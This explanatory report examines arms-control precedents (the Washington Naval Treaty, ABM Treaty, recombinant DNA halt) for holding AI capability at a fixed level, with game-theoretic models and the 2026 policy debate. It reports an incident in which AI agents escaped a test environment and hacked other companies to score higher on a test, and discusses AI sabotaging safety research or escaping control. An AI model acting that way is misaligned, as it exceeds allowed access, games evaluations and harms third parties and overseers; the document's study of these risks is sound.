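# Arms Limits and Technology Freezes as Precedents for Holding AI Capability

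## What a capability hold is and why past freezes are studied

A capability hold is an agreement or rule that stops AI systems from becoming more capable than a set level while allowing people to use systems below it. Supporters want to set the level where AI already speeds up research, including AI safety research, but cannot yet escape human control. There is no finished example in AI, so anyone who wants to know whether a hold could last must look at other technologies that governments or scientists capped and kept using. The three closest cases are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships; the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles; and the halt that biologists called in 1974 to some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms.

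A hold would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build them in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of it and picks up much of its knowledge. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives scores, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In this second stage, models learn such things as solving science problems, writing code and acting as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can raise capability by using more compute or by finding methods that get more out of the same amount (greater algorithmic efficiency),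 and a hold would have to deal with both.

Some proposals for American regulation suggest what a capability hold would mean inside a company. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) begin with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including models that companies keep for their own use. A government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on inference, the running of finished models, for outside customers. Customers would notice little, but companies would have no compute left for safety research, and Lifland and colleagues regard the pause as a stopgap. One of their replacements would reserve perhaps 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety work, with companies publishing nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Because of this publication, auditors would not have to decide which experiments are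 really about safety, and companies would have little reason to use that share for private advantage. Another option would let companies automate their AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. Newer models would become eligible as they aged, so this rule would slow development without holding capability at a fixed level.

### The case for a hold

The argument for a capability hold is that it gives developers time. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject for himself, has made the argument at most length. His *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) distinguishes three abilities that matter for building advanced AI without disaster. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development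 brings. Capability restraint, which includes capability holds, is the ability to steer development or hold it back when safety requires it.

Researchers must work out how to control each new generation of AI before developers build it. If they are too late, the worst case is human extinction. AI can do much of this work, and Carlsmith considers its help very important because human researchers in alignment (the study of how to make AI systems act on the goals their developers intend) are scarce and slow. But the time available still matters when AI does the research. If AI lets safety researchers do a year's work in a month but also cuts the gap between model generations from a year to a month, they are no better off than before.

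Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, treats this as a contest between two feedback loops. In one, AI labour makes AI more capable, which improves the labour. In the other, safe AI labour goes into safety, which makes it possible to use stronger AI safely. There may be a "sweet spot" where AI is capable enough to greatly improve all three abilities but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. A hold would make most sense at this level, which Carlsmith suggests as a focal point for restraint.

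It is unclear whether such a zone exists, or whether anyone could stay in it for long. Carlsmith especially doubts that anyone could stay in it, and his main worries about the plan also apply to a hold. People may be unable to get good safety work out of the systems, or to tell good work from bad. The systems may sabotage safety research while doing other work properly. Systems strong enough to help may also already have dangerous options of their own. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) adds some plainer causes of failure, of which a hold by itself addresses only the last: scarce data, tedious practical work, too little money, compute and staff, and too little time.

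The word "level" also poses a difficulty. Carlsmith's model puts capability on a single scale, but when a critic objected, he granted that real capability has many dimensions. An AI system can be excellent at mathematics and poor at running a long project. The simplification seems harmless for a general picture of the risks, but a rule that stops AI at a set level needs some scale to define that level.

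Carlsmith supports building the means of restraint but is much less sure about using them in every case. Restraint delays the benefits of AI. International versions tend to concentrate power over the technology, and a badly judged slowdown could give authoritarian governments the lead. Progress might also build up while the limit is in place and then reach a society that has had no chance to adapt.

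### How the idea reached public debate in 2026

Calls to pause AI go back at least to 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought then that they made little sense, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study, and so nobody could say what to do with the extra time. By September 2026 he had changed his mind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and argues that even a year or two more before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. This is the judgement of someone whose company has a stake in the matter, but it explains why the case for waiting might be stronger at an intermediate level of capability than at a low one.

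On 21 July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios (2026) reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, began to talk of pacing AI development. A week later employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capability might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop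 the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

The letter had 1,171 signatures at one early count and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about it. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wanted tools for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI backed the letter as a company in much the same terms, saying that at some point the acceleration may be so great that the world will need to pace it (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

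Amodei's essay of 12 September went further and called for a slower pace now. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also said that the agents in the OpenAI incident had acted as a swarm, and that a more capable swarm with no better alignment could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within six to twelve months. Elon Musk of SpaceX, Altman, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

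These leaders did not endorse a capability hold. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes speed limits on AI's improvement of itself. A speed limit would slow the growth of capability without ever requiring it to stop. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closer to a hold in November. Kaplan reports that he suggested companies commit not to cross common limits, based partly on pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text), until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a particular milestone. That would amount to a series of holds, each with a condition for ending it.

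Critics mostly attacked the people making the proposal and its likely effect on rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), saw the essay as a case for concentrating power with Anthropic. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, and others objected that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. Amodei had partly conceded this, acknowledging that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow by more than their lead over China. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) adds the profit motive and resistance from President Trump to the obstacles. Negotiators of earlier freezes also faced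 suspicion that a limit serves whoever is ahead and fear that a rival will not keep it.

### The vocabulary of limits

Most of the terms come from arms control. A qualitative limit restricts what a weapon or technology may be or do. The Washington treaty, for example, barred battleships from carrying guns larger than sixteen inches in calibre. A quantitative limit restricts how many units or what total amount a party may have, as when the ABM Treaty allowed no more than 100 interceptor missiles at a site. A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, often voluntary and often intended to last until rules are written. In 1974, biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments until the hazards were better understood. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a limit uses in place of what it is meant to restrain. Training compute is the obvious example for AI, since anyone with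 access to the records can count operations, but nobody can measure capability directly. The terms overlap. A limit on gun calibre is qualitative, and it also uses calibre as a proxy for fighting power.

A capability hold is a qualitative limit, so by itself it doesn't restrict how many copies of a permitted model run at once. That number could matter a good deal, since the incident that alarmed Amodei involved many agents working together. In the study of arms control, "substitution" means shifting effort from what an agreement limits to what it leaves unrestricted. A hold would also depend on some proxy, and Lifland and colleagues call their own pauses, compute shares and capability caps "imperfect proxies" for the risk they want to reduce.

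### Why only some precedents are close

Many of the best-known restrictions on weapons ban them entirely or limit only their use, rather than freezing them at an intermediate level. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war but left states free to make and keep them, and several states reserved the right to use them in retaliation.

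Total bans and limits on use both work differently from a hold. Under a total ban, any weapon an inspector finds is a violation, and there is no lawful stock to hide it in, though inspection is harder in biology, where the same equipment serves medicine and weapons. A limit on use does not restrict laboratories or factories. A breach happens in the open, and the fear of retaliation may be enough to prevent it. When parties freeze a technology partway up, lawful activity continues right up to the line. Engineers keep working, equipment keeps running, knowledge keeps growing, and the forbidden level may be only a short step from the permitted one. The parties then need verification, or ways to check that others are keeping the limit, that is precise enough to tell the two levels apart. They also need to know the breakout time, which is how long a party would take to get from the permitted level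 to the forbidden one after deciding to break the limit. These are the central problems for a capability hold, and bans and limits on use are much less informative about them.

Some proposals for AI fall between the types. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) describes an open letter that scientists, celebrities and faith leaders signed in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The proposal has the form of a ban, but it would leave many less capable AI systems in place, and someone would have to define where superintelligence begins. In practice it would need a limit somewhere below that point, and so would face most of the difficulties of a hold.

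Carlsmith makes a related distinction between "red-lighting", which means halting further progress, and "green-lighting", which means approving the next step once it is safe enough. A complete shutdown of AI development needs only red-lighting. A hold meant to buy time for alignment research must leave room for that research and include a way to decide when capability can rise again, so it is harder to design than a shutdown. The recombinant DNA halt is included alongside two arms treaties because the biologists meant it to be temporary.

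### The kinds of evidence

Game theory provides the most general evidence on whether a hold could last. Game theorists make assumptions about what each rival gains and how well it can observe the other, then work out when a rival does better by keeping a limit than by breaking it. Their models can show which conditions matter, but not whether the United States and China meet them.

Researchers study the historical cases, which include numerical ceilings on nuclear tests and uranium enrichment, to learn what kept the parties below the limit and what eventually changed. Archives and memoirs can reveal motives in some detail. But it is hard to separate causes with only a handful of cases, since a treaty may have survived because inspection was good or because neither side much wanted the weapon. Researchers who compare many agreements can check whether the features that look decisive in famous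 cases are associated with success more generally. These comparisons are subject to selection bias, because states tend to sign agreements they already expect to keep, and technologies that people quietly decided not to build leave few records.

Measurements of AI systems can only help establish whether anyone can define a level of capability, notice when a developer approaches it, and estimate how quickly a developer could pass it. Good measurements would make it possible to write down the terms of a hold. Only the record of earlier limits, read with some caution, can help us judge whether governments and companies would then keep to those terms.

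## What theory says about when rivals keep a limit

### Shared interests between enemies

Much of the theory of arms limits goes back to a small group of American strategists around 1960. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin thought that enemies could limit their weapons while remaining enemies, whereas people who wanted disarmament at the time usually expected it to follow or cause an easing of the Cold War. They wrote in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that the essential feature of arms control is "the recognition of the common interest" between rivals in how they arm.

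Thirty years later, the political scientist Robert Jervis reviewed this work in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* and found two postulates in it. The first is that hostile states almost always have some military interests in common, even though one would expect them to disagree most about military policy. Both can lose a war, and both pay to prepare for it. In Schelling's terms, from *The Future of Arms Control* (1961), these activities are not zero-sum, because one side can gain without the other losing. The second postulate, which follows from the first, is that a limit can serve a country's defence as well as a new weapon can.

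Their main example was surprise attack. When weapons give a large advantage to whoever strikes first, a government that wants peace may still attack because it expects to be attacked. Both governments are safer if neither can gain by striking first, and they can see this without liking or trusting each other. A capability hold between the United States and China would need a similar shared interest, such as a common fear of losing control of AI.

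### The security dilemma

Rivals may share an interest and still fail to act on it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins with hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but he will chase the rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay, and voicing that doubt gives them a reason to leave too.

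States also face the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade. A rival that builds ships in response may want only to be safe, but its ships give Britain a reason to build more. Even a government that is content with the status quo cannot bind its successors, so its good intentions don't reassure other states for long.

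The security dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A state can then protect itself without alarming others, and a treaty can limit only the threatening weapons. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the same weapons serve both purposes, because states can't tell whether a neighbour is arming out of fear or to attack.

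Jervis thinks that the fear of keeping an agreement while the other side cheats drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding, so it can risk some trust. Agreements have the best prospects when being cheated would do little harm but the collapse of the agreement would do a lot.

### A repeated game with a detection lag

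Theorists often model an arms limit as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does best if it arms while the other holds back, but both are worse off if both arm than if neither does. If the rivals meet only once, each should arm, but if they meet repeatedly, the prospect of losing the agreement can lead both to keep the limit, provided they care enough about the future and discover cheating soon enough.

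An example with invented numbers shows how soon cheating must be detected to deter it. Mutual restraint is worth 3 per period to each side. A side that cheats in secret while the other keeps the limit gets 5 per period. The cheating is discovered after *d* periods, when the agreement ends and both sides race openly for good, which is worth 1 per period to each. The discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff one period away counts for nine tenths of the same payoff today.

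Keeping the limit for ever is worth 3 + 3(0.9) + 3(0.9²) and so on, which adds up to 30. Cheating brings 5 for *d* periods and 1 from then on, which adds up to 50 − 40(0.9^*d*). Dividing both by ten gives a value per period, so restraint pays if

3 ≥ 5 − 4(0.9^*d*)

or, more simply, if 0.9^*d* is at least 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, the agreement survives a detection lag of six periods and fails at seven. The difference in value is small: cheating is worth about 2.87 per period with a lag of six and 3.09 with a lag of seven. Changing one number at a time moves the breaking point a good deal.

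| Change to the example | Longest lag at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| None | 6 periods |
| Undetected cheating worth 4, not 5 | 10 periods |
| Mutual restraint worth 4, not 3 | 13 periods |
| Open racing worth 0, not 1 | 8 periods |
| Discount factor 0.8, not 0.9 | 3 periods |

This calculation omits the payoff to a side that keeps the limit while its rival cheats, although Jervis gives that payoff great weight. The inequality tests only whether a side would want to cheat on a partner it expects to comply. A government deciding whether to sign has to allow for the chance that its partner will cheat, so the harm from being cheated matters a great deal to that decision.

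The example also assumes that a cheater loses its advantage on discovery. Suppose instead that it permanently keeps an advantage worth *w* per period. Cheating is then worth 5(1 − 0.9^*d*) + *w*(0.9^*d*), a weighted average of 5 and *w*. If *w* is at least 3, cheating is worth at least 3, whatever the lag. Even if *w* is exactly 3 and discovery takes only one period, cheating yields 3.2. Faster detection does not help, because the cheater is at least as well off after discovery as it was under the agreement. Daley (2026) makes a related point in *Proving the Negative*: a country that expects a durable lead in AI has little reason to accept monitoring.

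This result holds only if the cheater keeps its advantage no matter how early the rival finds out. If the advantage takes ten periods of work and the rival notices after three, the rival has seven periods to respond, and the cheater may end up back in an open race worth 1. So breakout time matters as much as the detection lag.

### Agreeing on the terms

The repeated game starts with an agreement already in place, whereas Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that rivals must choose an agreement before they face the problem of enforcing it. There are nearly always several treaties that both sides would prefer to none, but the sides rank them differently, so they must bargain over which to adopt.

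Caring about the future makes rivals easier to hold to an agreement, as the last row of the table suggests, but it can also delay the signing. If the terms will last a long time, it's worth holding out for better ones, so patient rivals might take years to sign a treaty even if they would keep almost any treaty they signed.

How the gains are divided also affects enforcement, because an unequal treaty lasts only while the worse-off side has reason to stay in it. If the terms give one side 4 per period and the other 2, instead of 3 each, the side with 2 has less to lose and will keep the limit only if its rival would discover cheating within two periods.

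### What inspection gives away

Inspection can expose secret cheating and let a government prove its compliance, yet states seldom use it, even though arming is expensive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspectors learn other things too. A visit to check that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also reveal how to attack the base, or how weak the forces there are.

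In their model, one state might arm and the other might respond with war or with arms of its own. The rivals can make a "closed" deal, which relies on spies, satellites and other means that need no cooperation, or an "open" deal with inspections. A closed deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here δ is the discount factor, λ is the chance that an effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming and conflict. *G* is how much better off a newly armed state would be than one caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying to arm. The left side is what a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. The faster a state can arm, and the more it would gain from arming, the more closely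 its rival must be able to watch it.

Inspections raise τ, but they also improve the inspecting state's prospects if it decides to attack or to arm. An open deal therefore requires inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states will not reach a deal, even when both would be better off with one.

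The severity of this trade-off depends on the weapon and the country. Inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear material at a few large plants, while a ban on turning freely produced material into bombs might take them into many military bases. Secretive governments with important secrets near the limited object have the most to fear from inspection. According to Daley's summary, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that, for technologies with both civilian and military uses, the difficulty is greatest where the two uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread in ordinary industry, as in biotechnology.

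Coe and Vaynman also argue that a proficient nuclear state needs less monitoring under a limit of a hundred weapons than under a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. This is mildly encouraging for limits that leave a technology in use. The argument supports a hold on AI capability only if systems somewhat above the permitted level would not be much more powerful than those at that level.

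They prove that if inspection revealed nothing else, a deal would be possible however great the temptation to cheat. This seems to contradict the example of lasting advantage, but the sides in their model can compensate each other. In the repeated game, restraint is worth 3 to each side and nobody can change that. Suppose that only one side could win a lasting 4 per period by cheating, and that discovery takes one period. Cheating is then worth 4.1 to that side and 1.4 to its rival. If they divided their joint 6 into 4.5 and 1.5, both would stay in. But if whichever side cheated first could win the lasting 4, each would need at least 4.1, and they have only 6 to share. A lasting lead is therefore much harder to bargain over when either side might seize it first than when only one known side can win it.

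The evidence for the trade-off comes from weapons inspections in Iraq, interwar arms negotiations, and the Cold War. Coe and Vaynman find that most limits covered weapons that rivals could monitor without inspectors. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but they involve only a handful of rivalries. Coe and Vaynman also rely heavily on officials' stated fears about inspection, and officials who disliked a limit for other reasons had a strong incentive to cite the risk of spying.

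### Where the effort goes instead

Governments can fully comply with an arms treaty that does little to slow their rivalry. Suppose a government has divided its budget so that the last dollar spent on ships, aircraft or submarines buys roughly the same amount of security. A cap on ships frees money, engineers and factories, and because the government is no less worried about its rival, it moves them to aircraft and submarines. This is the simplest form of substitution, and it doesn't require the government to act in bad faith.

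Domestic politics can also lead a treaty to increase spending on weapons it doesn't limit. According to Perkovich, in *No Losers*, American presidents usually need military leaders' support to get a treaty approved, and they usually secure it by funding other weapons.

Qualitative limits are especially open to substitution. A ceiling on total spending or tonnage covers every design, but a rule about one characteristic lets designers improve all the others and lets governments build more units. If a treaty caps the calibre of guns, the next ships can be faster, have thicker armour or fire farther, and there can be more of them. A rule's wording can also leave gaps. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the rules in force before the First World War banned poison gas only when projectiles released it, and that Germany used canisters for its first large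 chlorine attack.

Limiting a proxy makes the problem worse, because substitution gradually weakens the proxy's connection to what the parties care about. Gun calibre may be a fair guide to fighting power when the parties sign but a poor one after ten years of work on features the agreement doesn't limit. A cap on training compute would invite the same substitution by encouraging developers to work on algorithmic efficiency.

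Substitution also reduces the incentive to comply, even if the parties have broken no rule. In the repeated game, restraint is worth 3 per period, which is 2 more than open racing. If competition in other areas uses up half of this gain, the value of restraint falls to 2, and the longest tolerable detection lag falls from six periods to two.

Some substitution of one kind of competition for another may be welcome. The political scientist Samuel Huntington considered races in the quality of weapons safer than races in their number, according to a summary the Federation of American Scientists wrote for its members. If he was right, a cap on weapon numbers pushes rivals towards the safer kind of race, but a hold on AI capability would push them towards the less safe kind, in which they build more of the permitted systems.

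### Gray's objection

Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who influenced American nuclear policy from the 1970s, thought arms control "is either impossible or unimportant" (quoted in Payne 2020, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*). In *House of Cards* (1992) he argued that the hostility that makes a limit desirable also prevents rivals from agreeing on one, and that once hostility fades the limit hardly matters.

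Gray also doubted that rivals resemble each other as closely as the models require. His 1982 essay (reprinted in Gray, 2026) lists the beliefs that Washington brought to negotiations in the 1970s, including that both superpowers wanted to spend less on defence and would welcome a plateau in weaponry. Gray held that this was true of the United States but not of the Soviet Union. If a state prefers an open race to mutual restraint, ending the agreement does not punish it, so repeating the game gives it no reason to keep the limit.

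Dodge (2026) updates the objection in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study from the institute that Gray co-founded. She argues that the United States observes even the spirit of its treaties, while its adversaries ignore them when convenient and use them to hold back American weapons. Perkovich, who is much more favourable to arms control, partly agrees. He says that states without rival parties, independent organisations or a free press may find cheating less risky than democracies do. But he adds that the United States has tended to withdraw from agreements, whereas Russia has tended to cheat on them, and that the United States left the ABM Treaty while Russia was complying.

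Perkovich replies to Gray that political relations and arms restraint affect each other, so working on a limit can help bring about the better relations that a larger limit needs. Others argue that hostile states can reach agreements even without better relations. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of negotiation (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that governments have usually pursued several at once. Two hostile states may both sign a limit because each expects it to hurt the other more. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's recent book argues that leadership changes and social unrest create uncertainty about a rival, and that this uncertainty can make an agreement possible.

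In their work on inspection, Coe and Vaynman reply differently. They start with hostile states and argue that the obstacle to agreement is monitoring. They point to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which became possible after negotiators designed less revealing inspections. That case is not decisive, because Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in the same years. Jervis observed in 1991 that unprecedented progress in arms control had come together with unprecedented liberalisation in the Soviet Union, as Gray would have expected.

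Jervis also concedes to the sceptics that if leaders believe only military superiority deters an enemy, only one side can feel secure at a time, and no limit will satisfy both. But he notes that some restraint survived even in the Second World War, when neither side used poison gas against the other's forces in Europe. Gray's paradox does not adequately account for rivals who are hostile but fear the same thing. In the repeated game, mutual restraint is worth three times as much as open racing and can still last, so a limit can be both important and possible. Gray's reading of history is a good reason not to assume that real rivals have often had payoffs like these.

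### Conditions to look for

These arguments suggest five conditions under which a limit should be more likely to last:

- The limited object is visible, either from outside or through inspections that reveal little else.
- Breakout is slow enough for the other side to notice and respond before it loses anything it cannot get back.
- Each party can tolerate its position relative to the others, including the party with the worst terms.
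- Cheating gains little, and above all it does not win an advantage that outlasts discovery.
- The parties have a way to amend the limit as technology and the balance of power change.

Lamberth and Scharre give some support to the fourth condition. They conclude from past cases that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, and that governments comply mainly because they fear a response in kind. Perkovich provides the fifth condition, warning that a party whose position has worsened since signing will be tempted to cheat or leave unless the parties adjust the terms. The drawback of adjusting them is that each revision reopens the bargaining that Fearon describes.

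Historians can check most of these conditions without first knowing how a treaty ended. Shipyards and laboratories left records of how long things took to build, and intelligence services wrote down what they could and could not see. A limit that lasted for decades with most of the conditions missing would count against the theory, and so would one that collapsed with all of them in place. Substitution needs a separate check, because the parties may comply fully with a limit while competing in areas it does not cover.

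### What the models cannot settle

The payoffs of 3, 5 and 1 are assumptions, and the conclusions depend on them. Fearon observes that most of the work in theories of this kind is arguing about what states prefer, and that the theory itself gives no guidance on this. Nobody can measure what a government would gain from secret cheating in the same units as what it would lose from an open race. People can even disagree about which is larger, as Gray and the negotiators of the 1970s did.

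Rivals may fail to reach an agreement even when the calculation favours restraint. In the repeated game, racing from the start is also stable, because neither side gains by holding back alone. The inequality shows only when restraint could last if both sides expected it to. It also assumes that each state is a single decision-maker, whereas Perkovich argues that negotiated restraint becomes impossible when leaders expect to lose more at home by compromising than they gain.

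Testing the theory requires evidence, separate from the outcome, of what each government thought it would gain by cheating and how soon it expected to be caught. That evidence has to come from cabinet papers, budgets and intelligence estimates. If analysts instead infer the payoffs from the outcome, reasoning that a treaty lasted and so its members must have valued restraint, any outcome would fit the theory.

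## The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty is the oldest close precedent for a capability hold. Five powers stopped building battleships, limited the size and gun calibre of any they might build later, and kept using many of the ones they had. Historians also have the kind of evidence needed to test the theory. Naval and cabinet records survive from the leading powers, and American codebreakers read some of the telegrams in which the Japanese government told its negotiators how much they could concede.

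### How the powers came to agree

After the First World War, the winning countries competed to build warships. In 1916 the US Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history, and later plans would have produced about fifty modern battleships. Japan's parliament voted in 1920 for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, which carried battleship guns but gave up armour for speed. Britain planned eight very large ships in 1921. Japan's naval budget rose nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921, according to *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022), a sceptical study from the institute that Gray co-founded.

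The main reason for talks was cost. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, notes that the navy was the largest item in both the Japanese and American national budgets after the First World War. The United States could have afforded a naval arms race, but Japan could not, and neither could Britain after the expense of the war. A telegram from the British foreign secretary, cited in Global Maritime History's *Creating Foundations for Diplomacy*, shows that he feared a failed conference would force Britain into such a race.

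President Warren Harding, under pressure from Congress to call a conference, meant to use that fear. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that Harding planned to talk sweetly at first, then tell the other powers it was a race if they refused. On 12 November 1921 his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by naming the ships he wanted each navy to scrap. American naval advisers had hoped for 820,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), equal to Britain, and twice Japan's strength in most other classes. The treaty limited the United States to 525,000 tons of capital ships.

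The hardest bargaining was over Japan's share. The Americans offered Japan 60% of their own capital-ship tonnage, but the Japanese navy insisted on 70%. Its planners believed a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, just short of that margin, while at 60% it would be 1.67 times as strong, above the margin.

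Shortly before the conference, the Black Chamber, a secret American codebreaking bureau run by Herbert Yardley, broke the Japanese diplomatic code. According to a U.S. Army history, his team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months and learned the lowest ratio Japan would accept. *The Black Chamber* (2021), a history from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, says the decrypts were of "mixed importance". Some came late and repeated what newspapers had already printed, but the decrypts helped American negotiators push Japan down to its minimum.

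Japan had its own reasons to give way. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, asked naval leaders in Tokyo what to do. In the reply Costlow quotes, they considered a 70% ratio mandatory, but thought that if the conference broke up, a far more intense building race would follow and Japan could not match American numbers. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō also recognised that the treaty would shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat.

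Japan accepted 60% in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. An American fleet without forward bases would arrive weaker, which partly offset Japan's lower tonnage. Japan also kept its newest battleship, *Mutsu*, and Britain kept the huge battlecruiser *Hood*. The delegates signed on 6 February 1922.

### What the treaty limited

The treaty limited each power's total tonnage of capital ships and, separately, of aircraft carriers. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, contains the full text.

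| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The tonnage totals in the treaty give a capital-ship ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. Histories usually give the last two figures, for France and Italy, as 1.75, which fits the rounded totals of 500,000 and 300,000 tons that many writers use for the larger navies.

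The capital-ship totals were ceilings on replacement tonnage, so each fleet would reach its total only as old ships retired. In the meantime, the treaty named the ships each power could keep: 18 for the United States, 22 for Britain and 10 each for the others. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, including those under construction.

No power could start a new capital ship for ten years from 12 November 1921, with a few exceptions. Britain could build two, the United States could finish two, and France and Italy could begin new ships in 1927. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than sixteen inches.

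The treaty also restricted improvements to existing ships. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines, but with narrow exceptions it could not thicken a ship's side armour or change the calibre or number of its main guns. A capability hold would need a similar rule, because developers can keep improving an AI model after its first training run.

Aircraft carriers could displace up to 27,000 tons and carry guns of up to eight inches. Each power could also have two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and could build them from hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap. The treaty limited all other warships, including cruisers, destroyers and submarines, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit their numbers or total tonnage.

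All the weight limits depended on how the powers measured a ship. The negotiators agreed on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped for war but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. According to Naval Gazing (2018), the American delegates had objected to the most obvious method, which would have counted some fraction of a ship's fuel, water, ammunition and provisions. Under the agreed definition, a navy that needed to cross oceans could build long-range ships without their fuel counting toward its tonnage.

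The base freeze covered only specified territories. The United States could not add to its fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, but could in Hawaii. Japan accepted the same restriction for several island groups, including Formosa (now Taiwan) and the Kuriles. Britain accepted it for Hong Kong and its island possessions east of 110 degrees longitude, so it could still fortify Singapore.

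Any party could ask for a conference to amend the treaty if changed circumstances affected its security, and the United States had to call one after eight years to consider technical developments. The treaty was to run until at least 31 December 1936 and would end for every party two years after any one of them gave notice. It was in force for a little over 13 years, from 17 August 1923 to the end of 1936, although *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) refers to a 24-year period.

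### Counting ships without inspectors

The treaty included no right of inspection. Each power only had to tell the others which ships it was replacing, when it authorised and began building the new ones, and their displacement, length, beam and draft (how deep they sat in the water).

This was enough to count battleships. A battleship took years to build, in one of a few yards, and parliaments debated its cost in public. A government could hardly have hidden an extra ship from foreign naval attachés, and its rivals would have had time to respond before the ship was ready.

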